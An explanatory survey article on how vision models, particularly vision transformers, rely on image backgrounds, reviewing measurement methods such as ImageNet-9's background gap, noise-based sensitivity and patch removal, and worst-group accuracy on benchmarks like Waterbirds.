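# Reliance of Vision Models on Image Backgrounds and Its Effect on Worst-Group Accuracy

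## Image classifiers, vision transformers and spurious correlations

An image classifier is a program that labels what a photograph shows, such as "cow" or "horse". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's answers fit a collection of labelled examples. These networks often use the background as evidence of what an object is, and they make mistakes when the object appears in unusual surroundings.

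*A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) shows a photograph of a cow that a classifier labels as a horse. A man holding a rein stands beside the cow, and men with reins usually appear in pictures of horses. The cow is the object, or foreground, which is the part of the image that the label names. Everything else is background, including the man and the rein, though both are objects in everyday speech. The link between reins and the label "horse" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. Such a correlation need not be an accident of the data, since horses do wear reins more often than cows, but wearing a rein does not determine an animal's species.

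Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, put this into a formula. They treat an image $x$ as the product of two kinds of features,

$$x = \rho(z^{inv}, z^{e}),$$

where $z^{inv}$ stands for the invariant features that make the label correct (for a waterbird, webbed feet or the colour of its feathers), $z^{e}$ stands for features of the environment, such as a lake, and $\rho$ turns both into pixels. A label and an environment together define a group, for example waterbirds on land.

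### Why training favours background cues

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the procedure searches for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. No term in the formula depends on where in the image the evidence lies. If a cue predicts the label in the training set, using it lowers the loss, whether the cue belongs to the animal or the man next to it.

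Suppose a training set holds 500 horses and 500 cows, with a rein in 450 of the horse pictures and 10 of the cow pictures. The rule "a rein means a horse, no rein means a cow" classifies 940 of the 1,000 images correctly without using any information about the animals. It misclassifies every cow pictured with a rein, but those 10 images barely affect the average accuracy. Real datasets can be as lopsided. In Waterbirds, a standard test set of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, Ghosal and colleagues count 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images, a little over one per cent.

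A network that correctly classifies the training images with unusual backgrounds may still rely on backgrounds, because a large network can memorize a few dozen such images individually. A mid-sized network that Ghosal and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached 100% accuracy on every training group. On new images, its average accuracy was 96.8%, but its worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group where it does worst) was 89.3%.

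Backgrounds contain a lot of information about an image's class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with the object removed. The networks reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, both on other images without objects and on ordinary photographs, while guessing among the nine classes would give 11%. A classifier that ignored this information would be less accurate, so ERM favors using it.

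### Shortcut learning

Researchers knew about the problem before vision transformers existed. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through a commercial labelling service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

They then measured the effect with camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in place, so its background hardly changes between pictures. They trained a convolutional network, the dominant type at the time, on images from 10 locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken at those locations on other days and on images from 9 new locations. Both tests used the same 15 kinds of animal as the training. The network mislabelled 19.06% of images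 at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones.

Cropping each picture to a box around the animal, which removed most of the background, cut both error rates by more than half, to 8.14% and 19.56%. The gap between old and new places shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but it grew in relative terms, with errors at new places 115% more frequent for full images and 140% more frequent for crops. The crops still contain some vegetation, and lighting, camera type and angle of view also vary with location, so the experiment doesn't show that the background alone causes the remaining gap.

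Two years later, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped such failures under the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In their account, only some of all possible rules fit the training images. Some of those also work on new images from the same source, and only a few of these, including the rule the designers intended, still work when the source changes.

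Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always lie at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the figures were placed elsewhere. The training data gave no way to determine that shape was the intended rule. The design of the network also matters, since they note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut.

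Geirhos and colleagues attribute models' reliance on backgrounds to discriminative learning, which trains a model only to tell classes apart. The model can use any feature that reliably separates cows from horses, and it doesn't have to represent the whole cow. They also doubt that larger datasets solve the problem, because a billion photographs would still tend to show cows on grass. People also use context and recognize objects faster in expected surroundings, but their accuracy drops much less than the models' when the context is missing.

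### How a vision transformer works

Most recent work on background reliance concerns vision transformers (ViTs). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 196. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of fixed length $D$, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also includes the CLS token (short for "class"), a vector that corresponds to no part of the image. Its starting value is the same for every image, and the network uses its final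 state as the summary of the whole image.

These 197 vectors, or tokens, pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens. Every token yields three new vectors by learned linear maps: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, the network compares its query with the keys of all tokens and turns the results into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

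$A_{ij}$ is computed with the softmax function, which makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. If the scaled scores for a patch of cow, a patch of rein and a patch of sky are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Vaswani and colleagues explain that without this division, vectors with many entries would produce very large scores, the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, and tiny gradients would slow training.

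A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, so one head can link neighbouring patches while another links distant ones. The layer joins the heads' outputs, maps them back to length $D$ and adds them to the tokens' previous states. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the layer adds the result to that token's state.

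The common sizes differ in depth and width. The figures below for B, L and H come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues. Those for S come from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), and those for the two largest sizes come from *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025).

| Size | Layers | Vector length $D$ | Heads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
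| S (small) | 12 | 384 | 6 | 21 million |
| B (base) | 12 | 768 | 12 | 86 million |
| L (large) | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 307 million |
| H (huge) | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 632 million |
| G (giant) | 40 | 1,536 | 24 | 1.1 billion |
| 7B | 40 | 4,096 | 32 | 6.7 billion |

The CLS token has a query like any other token, so in each layer and head it assigns a weight to every patch. Averaging these weights over the heads and arranging them as a grid over the image gives the layer's attention map. Researchers often present these maps as pictures of where a model "looks".

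Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so after the first layer the vector at each patch contains at least a little information from every other patch, and often much more. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads gather information from most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stay local. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) likewise found that ViTs mix global information early. They also found that ViTs preserve information about location, and that adding each layer's output to the previous state carries features strongly from low layers to high ones. The last-layer vector at the cow's shoulder can therefore still describe the shoulder while also containing information about the rein.

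### Pretraining

Developers rarely train a ViT from scratch for a task like telling cows from horses. They first pretrain it on a large general collection of images. Four kinds of pretraining recur in the research on backgrounds:

- In supervised pretraining, the model learns to predict labels that people have assigned to images, as in the original ViT and in DeiT, a version that uses only the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k.
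- In self-distillation, the method of the DINO family, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on a different crop of the same image, without any labels.
- In masked reconstruction, the model learns to fill in the pixels of patches that the procedure has removed, 75% of them in the masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*.
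- In image-text pretraining, the method of CLIP, the model learns to predict which caption belongs to which image.

Caron and colleagues build the teacher in DINO as a running average of the student's past weights. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, which may contain nothing but grass. From such a crop, the student must still match the teacher's output for most of the image, including the cow. Siméoni and colleagues trained the newer DINOv3 on a curated set of about 1.7 billion web images, combining this objective with a second one in which the model reconstructs the features of hidden patches. MAE hides patches at random and weights the error equally across them, so a patch of sky counts as much as a patch of cow. Unlike these methods, supervised training uses labels that name the object, but the labels do not mark where it is.

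### Frozen features, linear probes and text prompts

After pretraining, a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training all of its weights further on the new task, or leave the weights as they are. In the second case the features are frozen, and the simplest classifier to put on top of them is a linear probe. If $z$ is the final CLS vector, the probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

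and training changes only $W$ and $b$. For a ViT-B and two classes these hold 1,538 numbers, next to 86 million in the network. The probe can use only what a weighted sum can read off the features, which may be much less than the network could deliver after further training. With MAE and a ViT-L, He and colleagues reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% with fine-tuning.

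Training a probe on a frozen network can still favor using the background, because the probe is also fit by minimizing average loss. If $z$ encodes both the cow and the rein, the probe will give more weight to whichever better separates the training labels. The classifier that mistook the cow for a horse was a linear classifier on ViT features.

CLIP models can perform zero-shot classification, meaning they can classify images without any training on the task. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, presented it as a way to transfer a model to many existing datasets through natural-language prompts. The user writes a short text for each class, the model turns the texts and the image into vectors, and it predicts the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. A bare class name works less well than a phrase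 resembling a caption, and *CHiLS* (2023), a paper on improving such prompts, gives "A photo of a {}" as the standard template. Because no probe is fitted, zero-shot classification does not pick up correlations from a task's training set, but it retains those in the captioned images used to train CLIP.

### Four separate questions

In the example of the cow and the rein, four things need separate measurements: where the model attends, what its features contain, what the classifier on top uses, and how the model scores on the worst group. Attention maps show where the model attends. The vectors at the cow's patches may carry information about the rein even when the attention map covers only the cow, and a probe can give that information a large weight or none. The worst group here might be the cows that stand next to a man with a rein.

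## Measuring how much a prediction depends on the background

To find out whether a classifier uses the background, researchers change the background of an image, leave the object alone, and record what happens to the prediction. Let $p(y \mid o, b)$ be the probability a model assigns to the correct label $y$ when object $o$ appears on background $b$. The model's background reliance on this image is the change

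$$p(y \mid o, b) - p(y \mid o, b')$$

when another background $b'$ replaces $b$. Most studies average this over many images, often with accuracy in place of the probability. Suppose an editor removed the man and the rein from the photograph of the cow, and the label then changed from "horse" to "cow". The man and the rein would have been part of the reason for the mistake.

The networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on images without objects could predict the label from the background alone. This is limited evidence of dependence on the background, because it doesn't show whether a network trained on ordinary photographs uses the background when the object is in plain view. For example, a birdwatcher can guess "duck" from a picture of an empty pond and still recognize a duck in a car park.

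### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to measure directly how much models rely on backgrounds. They took ImageNet photographs that came with a box around the object and sorted them into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They then used the GrabCut algorithm to trace the object inside each box. They checked the test-set cut-outs by hand and discarded those that missed the object or kept much of the original background.

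They recombined the pieces into seven variants of every image. They filled the hole left by a removed object by copying a strip of the surrounding background over it. They avoided using a neural network to generate the missing part, because it might have learned that insects sit on flowers and would then add an insect to the gap. The last column below gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on the original images.

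| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 86.0% |
| Only-BG-B | black box | unchanged | 32.9% |
| Only-BG-T | covered with background | unchanged | 40.5% |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 42.2% |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | 63.2% |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a random image of the same class | 73.8% |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a random image of a random class | 53.6% |
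| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a random image of the next class in the list | 48.8% |

Accuracy falls by 32.4 points from Original to Mixed-Rand, but the mismatch between object and background doesn't explain all of that. The network already loses 12.2 points on Mixed-Same, where the new background still fits the label. Cutting out an object leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old scene, and either can lower accuracy. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand share these flaws and differ only in whether the background agrees with the label. Xiao and colleagues therefore define the background gap as

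$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand},$$

which is 73.8 − 53.6 = 20.2 points for this network.

The subtraction works only if the flaws lower accuracy equally in both variants. That may not hold exactly, since a fish with ragged edges could be easier to recognize in water than on a road. The gap also slightly understates the effect of a mismatched background, because backgrounds in Mixed-Rand are chosen without regard to the object's class, so about one image in nine gets a matching background by chance.

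In 2020, Xiao and colleagues found gaps between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy of 13 to 22 points for networks they trained on an enlarged version of the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. ResNet-50's gap was 14.3 points with the first training set and 6.0 with the second. They suspected that ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes make a network rely on details of the object, but training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Adding more images of the same classes hardly changed it, and they did not determine the cause. Training on Mixed-Rand images removed the gap, with the network scoring 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. This network scored 73.2% on the original images, almost 13 points below the network trained on those images.

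The same experiments show that one network can be better than another at classifying images from the background alone, yet depend less on the background when the object is present. Of five networks trained on ImageNet, the most accurate classified 20.6% of the Only-BG-T images correctly and had a gap of 7.8 points, compared with 15.7% and 13.6 points for the least accurate.

An average over random backgrounds is also a mild test. Xiao and colleagues searched for the most harmful background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network predict the background's class. Some insect backgrounds had this effect on up to 52% of non-insect objects.

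Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, compare newer models on the same test. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, scores 93.1% on Mixed-Same and 87.1% on Mixed-Rand with a ViT-B, so its gap is 6.0 points. With a ViT-L the scores are 95.5% and 90.2%, a gap of 5.3. Aniraj and colleagues report that both do worse on this measure than convolutional networks and vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k with labels, and conclude that advanced pretraining does not in itself make a model robust to backgrounds. (Their own method, which hides the background from the classifying network, has a gap of 2.4.)

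The gaps for the two sizes of DINOv2 differ by 0.7 points, or about 28 of the 4,050 test images. The ViT-L has the smaller gap, but its error rate grows by a larger factor. A random background raises the ViT-B's error rate from 6.9% to 12.9%, slightly less than double, and the ViT-L's from 4.5% to 9.8%, slightly more than double. A smaller gap in points may therefore reflect higher overall accuracy rather than weaker dependence on the background.

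### Adding noise to the object or the background

Pasting an object into another picture creates an unrealistic scene. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues instead kept the original scene and added random noise to either the object or the background. This requires exact outlines of the objects, so they paid workers to draw them for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. They called the dataset RIVAL10.

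For an image $x$ and a mask $m$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the two noisy versions are

$$\tilde{x}_{fg} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad \tilde{x}_{bg} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + n \odot (1-m)\big),$$

where $n$ holds a random number for each pixel, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and clipping keeps the results within the range of valid colours. Moayeri and colleagues used seven strengths of noise and repeated each test ten times per image. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar{a}$ their mean, the relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) of a model is

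$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}.$$

The RFS ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest difference possible at the model's mean accuracy, so models that tolerate noise well can be compared with models that don't. If a model's accuracy is 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background, its mean is 70%, and the two accuracies could differ by at most 60 points. Its RFS is therefore 20/60, or 0.33. Accuracies of 90% and 98% differ by only 8 points, but the largest possible difference is 12, so the RFS is 0.67.

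Moayeri and colleagues fitted linear probes to frozen networks, and all models exceeded 90% accuracy on clean images. ResNets with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to cause mistakes, had the lowest RFS. This was unexpected because earlier work had linked background reliance to greater vulnerability to such alterations. Contrastive training also lowered the score in both ResNets and transformers. It teaches a network which items belong together, such as two versions of one image in SimCLR or an image and its caption in CLIP.

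Under weak noise, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets, but their RFS rose as the noise grew stronger, while that of ResNets stayed mostly flat. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift attention away from a badly corrupted region, but they measured accuracy, not attention weights. DeiT models scored much lower than the original ViTs, which were trained on more data with less data augmentation. Transformers that used patches of 32 × 32 pixels also scored lower than those that used patches of 16 × 16.

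They also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and fitted new probes to the resulting images. Only the probes on the transformers' features were still highly accurate. These features evidently contain much information about the object, even in models whose predictions also depend on the background.

RFS has limits as a measure of reliance. It is a ratio, so it falls either when a model becomes more sensitive to the background or when it becomes less sensitive to the object. Adding noise to a region also weakens the evidence there without replacing it with contrary evidence. A model that correctly classifies a landbird in front of a noisy lake may still label it a waterbird when the lake is sharp. ImageNet-9 tests models on conflicting backgrounds like this, but RIVAL10 does not. Noise of equal strength per pixel could also exaggerate a model's sensitivity to large regions, but Moayeri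 and colleagues got similar results when they equalized the total amount of noise.

GradCAM uses a network's gradients to highlight the image regions behind a prediction. These regions overlapped with the object to a similar degree in all models, although the models differed widely in RFS. GradCAM alone would therefore not have shown most of the differences found by adding noise.

### Removing one patch at a time

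Covering part of an image with noise, black boxes or grey fill adds something new to it, and a network may respond to the fill instead of the missing content. In one demonstration, a ResNet-50 labelled a partly blacked-out panda "soccer ball" and a small bird "crossword puzzle". Vision transformers accept sequences of any length, so researchers can remove patches instead of filling them. With the patches removed, the transformers classified the same images correctly.

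Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, who give this demonstration, turn the property into a measure. They run a ViT-B on an image of 196 patches and note the probability $\hat{y}$ of the correct label. Then they run it again 196 times, each time without one patch. The influence of patch $k$ is the resulting loss of probability,

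$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}.$$

With a box around the object, they compare the patches outside it with those inside in two ways:

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{mean of } \Delta_k \text{ inside the box}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest } \Delta_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{largest } \Delta_k \text{ inside the box}}.$$

TSI stands for "token spuriosity index". If the most influential patch outside the box changes the predicted probability by 0.06 and the most influential one inside changes it by 0.10, M-TSI is 0.6. Values above 1 mean that patches outside the box matter more.

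Kang and colleagues applied this to three ViT-B models, one trained with supervised learning, one with DINO and one with MAE. They used the ImageNet validation images but left out 11,221 in which the box covers nearly the whole picture.

| Images | Measure | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,317 that all three models classify correctly | M-TSI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| | A-TSI | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
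| 12,458 that at least one model misclassifies | M-TSI | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| | A-TSI | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On correctly classified images, DINO depends on patches outside the box about half as much as the other two models. All three models have the same architecture, so the difference comes from training. The difference nearly disappears on the harder images. Kang and colleagues also conclude that the models rely more on spurious features when they misclassify an image. M-TSI supports this for all three models, but A-TSI is lower on misclassified images for the supervised model and MAE.

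DINO did well on a test that removes single patches from a natural photograph, while DINOv2 had a large background gap on a test that replaces the whole scene. These results seem to conflict, but both the models and the tests differ. Given these results and the low RFS of contrastive models, it is not yet clear whether training without labels generally reduces background reliance.

Leaving out one patch at a time can underestimate how much a model depends on a cue that is spread over the image. If a hundred patches show grass, removing one leaves ninety-nine, and the prediction may barely change even if the model depends heavily on grass. The method is better at finding compact cues, and Kang and colleagues found many images in which the decisive patches lay on a watermark.

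The box is another source of error. Ping-pong balls, hockey pucks and space bars had the highest average M-TSI in all three models among correctly classified images, with values from 2.56 to 4.99. These objects can be as small as a single patch, and a model that uses the table and the players to recognize a ping-pong ball is arguably using context sensibly. Some boxes are also inconsistent, surrounding a few plants in one photograph of rapeseed and the whole field in another. The index therefore measures reliance on whatever lies outside the box, which Kang and colleagues treat as an approximation of reliance on spurious cues.

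The index was checked against a test with noise inside and outside the object on 4,375 images. The two methods agreed on which region mattered more in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases, depending on the model and the index. Agreement was highest for DINO and lowest for the supervised model, where it was not far above the 50% expected by chance.

A-TSI can also be estimated from attention maps, which avoids the 196 extra runs per image that patch removal requires. For DINO, this estimate correlated strongly with the A-TSI from patch removal (0.81 on correctly classified images). For the supervised model, the correlation was only 0.23, so its attention maps are weak evidence of which patches its predictions depend on.

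### Animals in common and uncommon settings

Another approach uses natural photographs with different backgrounds instead of edited images. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection, CounterAnimal, as photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. One part shows the animals in typical surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and the other shows them in less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. Models consistently score lower on the second part, with a drop of 15.0 points for a CLIP model with a ViT-L.

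These photographs contain no cut-out edges, but the animal differs as well as the background. A polar bear on dirt is a different bear from the one on snow, and it may be farther away, in another pose or half hidden. To measure how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the background, Rubinstein and colleagues outlined the animal with a segmentation model, filled the rest with grey and cropped the image to the animal. If the background had caused the whole drop, accuracy on the two parts should then have been about equal, but a gap of 8.5 points remained. The procedure used the correct label to decide which of several outlines was the animal. Without the label, the gap was similar, at 8.8 points.

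By this estimate, the background accounts for at most 6.5 of the 15 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the animals in uncommon settings are harder to classify for various other reasons. The background may account for even less than 6.5 points, since the crop also enlarges small animals. In a second test, which used AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP that receives the outline as an extra input, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence that the animals are harder to classify, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background and may use it.

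Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reach an even lower estimate using a different method. They add that CounterAnimal's images were split into easy and hard groups according to CLIP's accuracy, so the split itself accounts for some of CLIP's drop. In their own test, a CLIP ViT-B model misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones.

To find the cause of each error, they sort the patches of an image into groups with similar features, block attention to one group at a time, and measure how much the similarity between the image and the text of the predicted class drops. If the groups that cause the largest drops lie mainly on the background, they count the error as driven by the background. They classified 6.2% of the errors on the easy images and 7.3% on the hard ones this way. Multiplying by the error rates gives about 2.0% of all easy images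 and 3.4% of all hard ones, so background-driven errors would explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar that CLIP labelled a cheetah.

The difference between 1.4 and 6.5 points may come partly from the different sizes of the two CLIP models, and probably also from the counting rule. If a model mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah mainly because of its spotted coat, Agarwal and colleagues attribute the error to the object, even if replacing the patch of savannah with a different background would have prevented it. Their figure is better read as the share of errors caused mainly by the background than as the share that a different background would have prevented.

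### Placing the same object in twenty backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues then built a test set, COVAR, in which they control the changes themselves. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model place each object in 20 settings, including a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. CLIP with a ViT-B was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 images than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for three classes and by more than 50 points for three others.

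Unlike ImageNet-9, COVAR has no counterpart to Mixed-Same, which would consist of images that went through the same editing but kept a fitting background. An editing model can change the animal's outline, texture or lighting along with its surroundings, so it is unclear how much of the 23.78 points comes from these other changes. The error analysis suggests that backgrounds play a part, since they drove 15.6% of errors on COVAR, against 6.7% on CounterAnimal.

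They went on to vary the object in each of the new settings by changing its size or the viewpoint, flipping or rotating the image, moving the object and cropping. They tested 18 models, all of them CLIP or close relatives. Moving the object or mirroring the image from left to right had little effect. Size and viewpoint did the most harm, as in this example of a ViT-L trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of captioned web images:

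| COVAR images | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by the background | The same as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| New background and viewpoint | 30.3% | 17.1% | 11.9% |
| New background and size | 32.6% | 30.2% | 20.4% |

The last column follows from the other two. Agarwal and colleagues emphasize that a change of viewpoint barely changes the share of errors that are background-driven, and infer that it makes models worse in general without making them more dependent on the background. Counted over all images, however, background-driven errors still double, because errors of every kind become much more common. A change of size more than triples background-driven errors by the same count.

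Larger models were more accurate on COVAR, but the background did not drive a clearly smaller share of their errors. In the images with altered object size, smaller patches reduced this share, as in RIVAL10. Among the DataComp models of size B, it was 30.5% with patches of 16 × 16 pixels and 50.7% with patches of 32 × 32. The pattern is less consistent in images where only the background was new. In OpenAI's original CLIP models of size B, the larger patches gave a slightly lower share there (14.0% against 15.6%).

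## Worst-group accuracy and the test sets behind it

Measuring background reliance directly requires edited images, object outlines or many extra runs of the model. Most research on spurious correlations uses a simpler method. Each test image has two labels, one for the object and one for the spurious cue, and researchers report the accuracy on the combination of labels where the model does worst.

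### Average risk and worst-group risk

Each pair of a label $y$ and a value of the cue is one group, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of images in group $g$, and $p_g$ the group's share of the data. The average risk of a model with weights $\theta$ is its expected loss over all images,

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \sum_g p_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

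and the worst-group risk is the largest expected loss in any group,

$$R_{\text{wg}}(\theta) = \max_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest accuracy on any group, $\text{WGA} = \min_g \text{acc}_g$. Worst-group risk is the corresponding measure for loss, and even a group that makes up one per cent of the data can determine it by itself.

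Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from the broader goal of doing well on any mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A model's worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on its accuracy for any mixture of the same groups. This bound does not cover images outside those groups, such as a duck in a car park.

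### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB and pasting them onto scenes from Places, a collection of landscape and interior photographs. They used the outline that CUB includes for each bird. According to *AIM* (2025), CUB holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

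Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the number of images in each group:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

In training, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, half of each class appears on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues chose the even split to measure the rare groups accurately. With the training proportions, only about 64 of the 1,284 test waterbirds would have stood on land.

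A classifier that predicted the type of bird from the background alone would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. On the test set it would be right on 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of 5,794, or exactly 50%. Its worst-group accuracy would be 0%, because it would classify every image correctly in two groups and none in the other two.

Some papers would still give this classifier an average test accuracy of 95%. Sagawa and colleagues measure the accuracy in each test group and weight the results by the groups' shares of the training set, and *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) does the same. The choice of weights can change the average a lot. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 with ERM that correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land, 73.3% of landbirds on water, 72.6% of waterbirds on land and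 96.3% of waterbirds on water. The average is 97.3% when weighted by training shares, which is the figure they report, and 85.9% when weighted by the number of test images.

This can mislead when one table combines results from several papers. Rammohan and colleagues list that ResNet-50 (97.3% average, 72.6% worst group) next to a linear probe on a small DINOv2 model (88.7% average, 72.7% worst group). The difference in average accuracy may come largely from the weighting. Worst-group accuracy doesn't have this problem because it isn't weighted.

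In a second version of Waterbirds, all training birds appear on the matching background. Two of the four groups therefore have no training images, and a model could label every training image correctly from the background alone.

### Other test sets

The other common test sets differ in what the cue is, how the test images break the correlation, and whether the cue is in a different part of the image from the object.

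| Test set | Label | Cue | Training images | Test images | Cue separate from the object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, one-to-one | dog breed | scene | each breed mostly in its own scene | each breed in another breed's scene | yes |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | dog breed | scene | two breeds share two scenes | the pairs of breeds swap scenes | yes |
| MetaShift Cat vs. Dog | cat or dog | indoors or outdoors | all cats indoors, all dogs outdoors | the reverse | yes |
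| MetaShift Animals | eight animals | tagged context | one set of contexts per animal | other contexts for the same animal | mostly |
| UrbanCars | urban or country car | background and a second object | most cars match both cues | cars with matching and conflicting cues | yes |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | very few blond men | about the same proportions | no |

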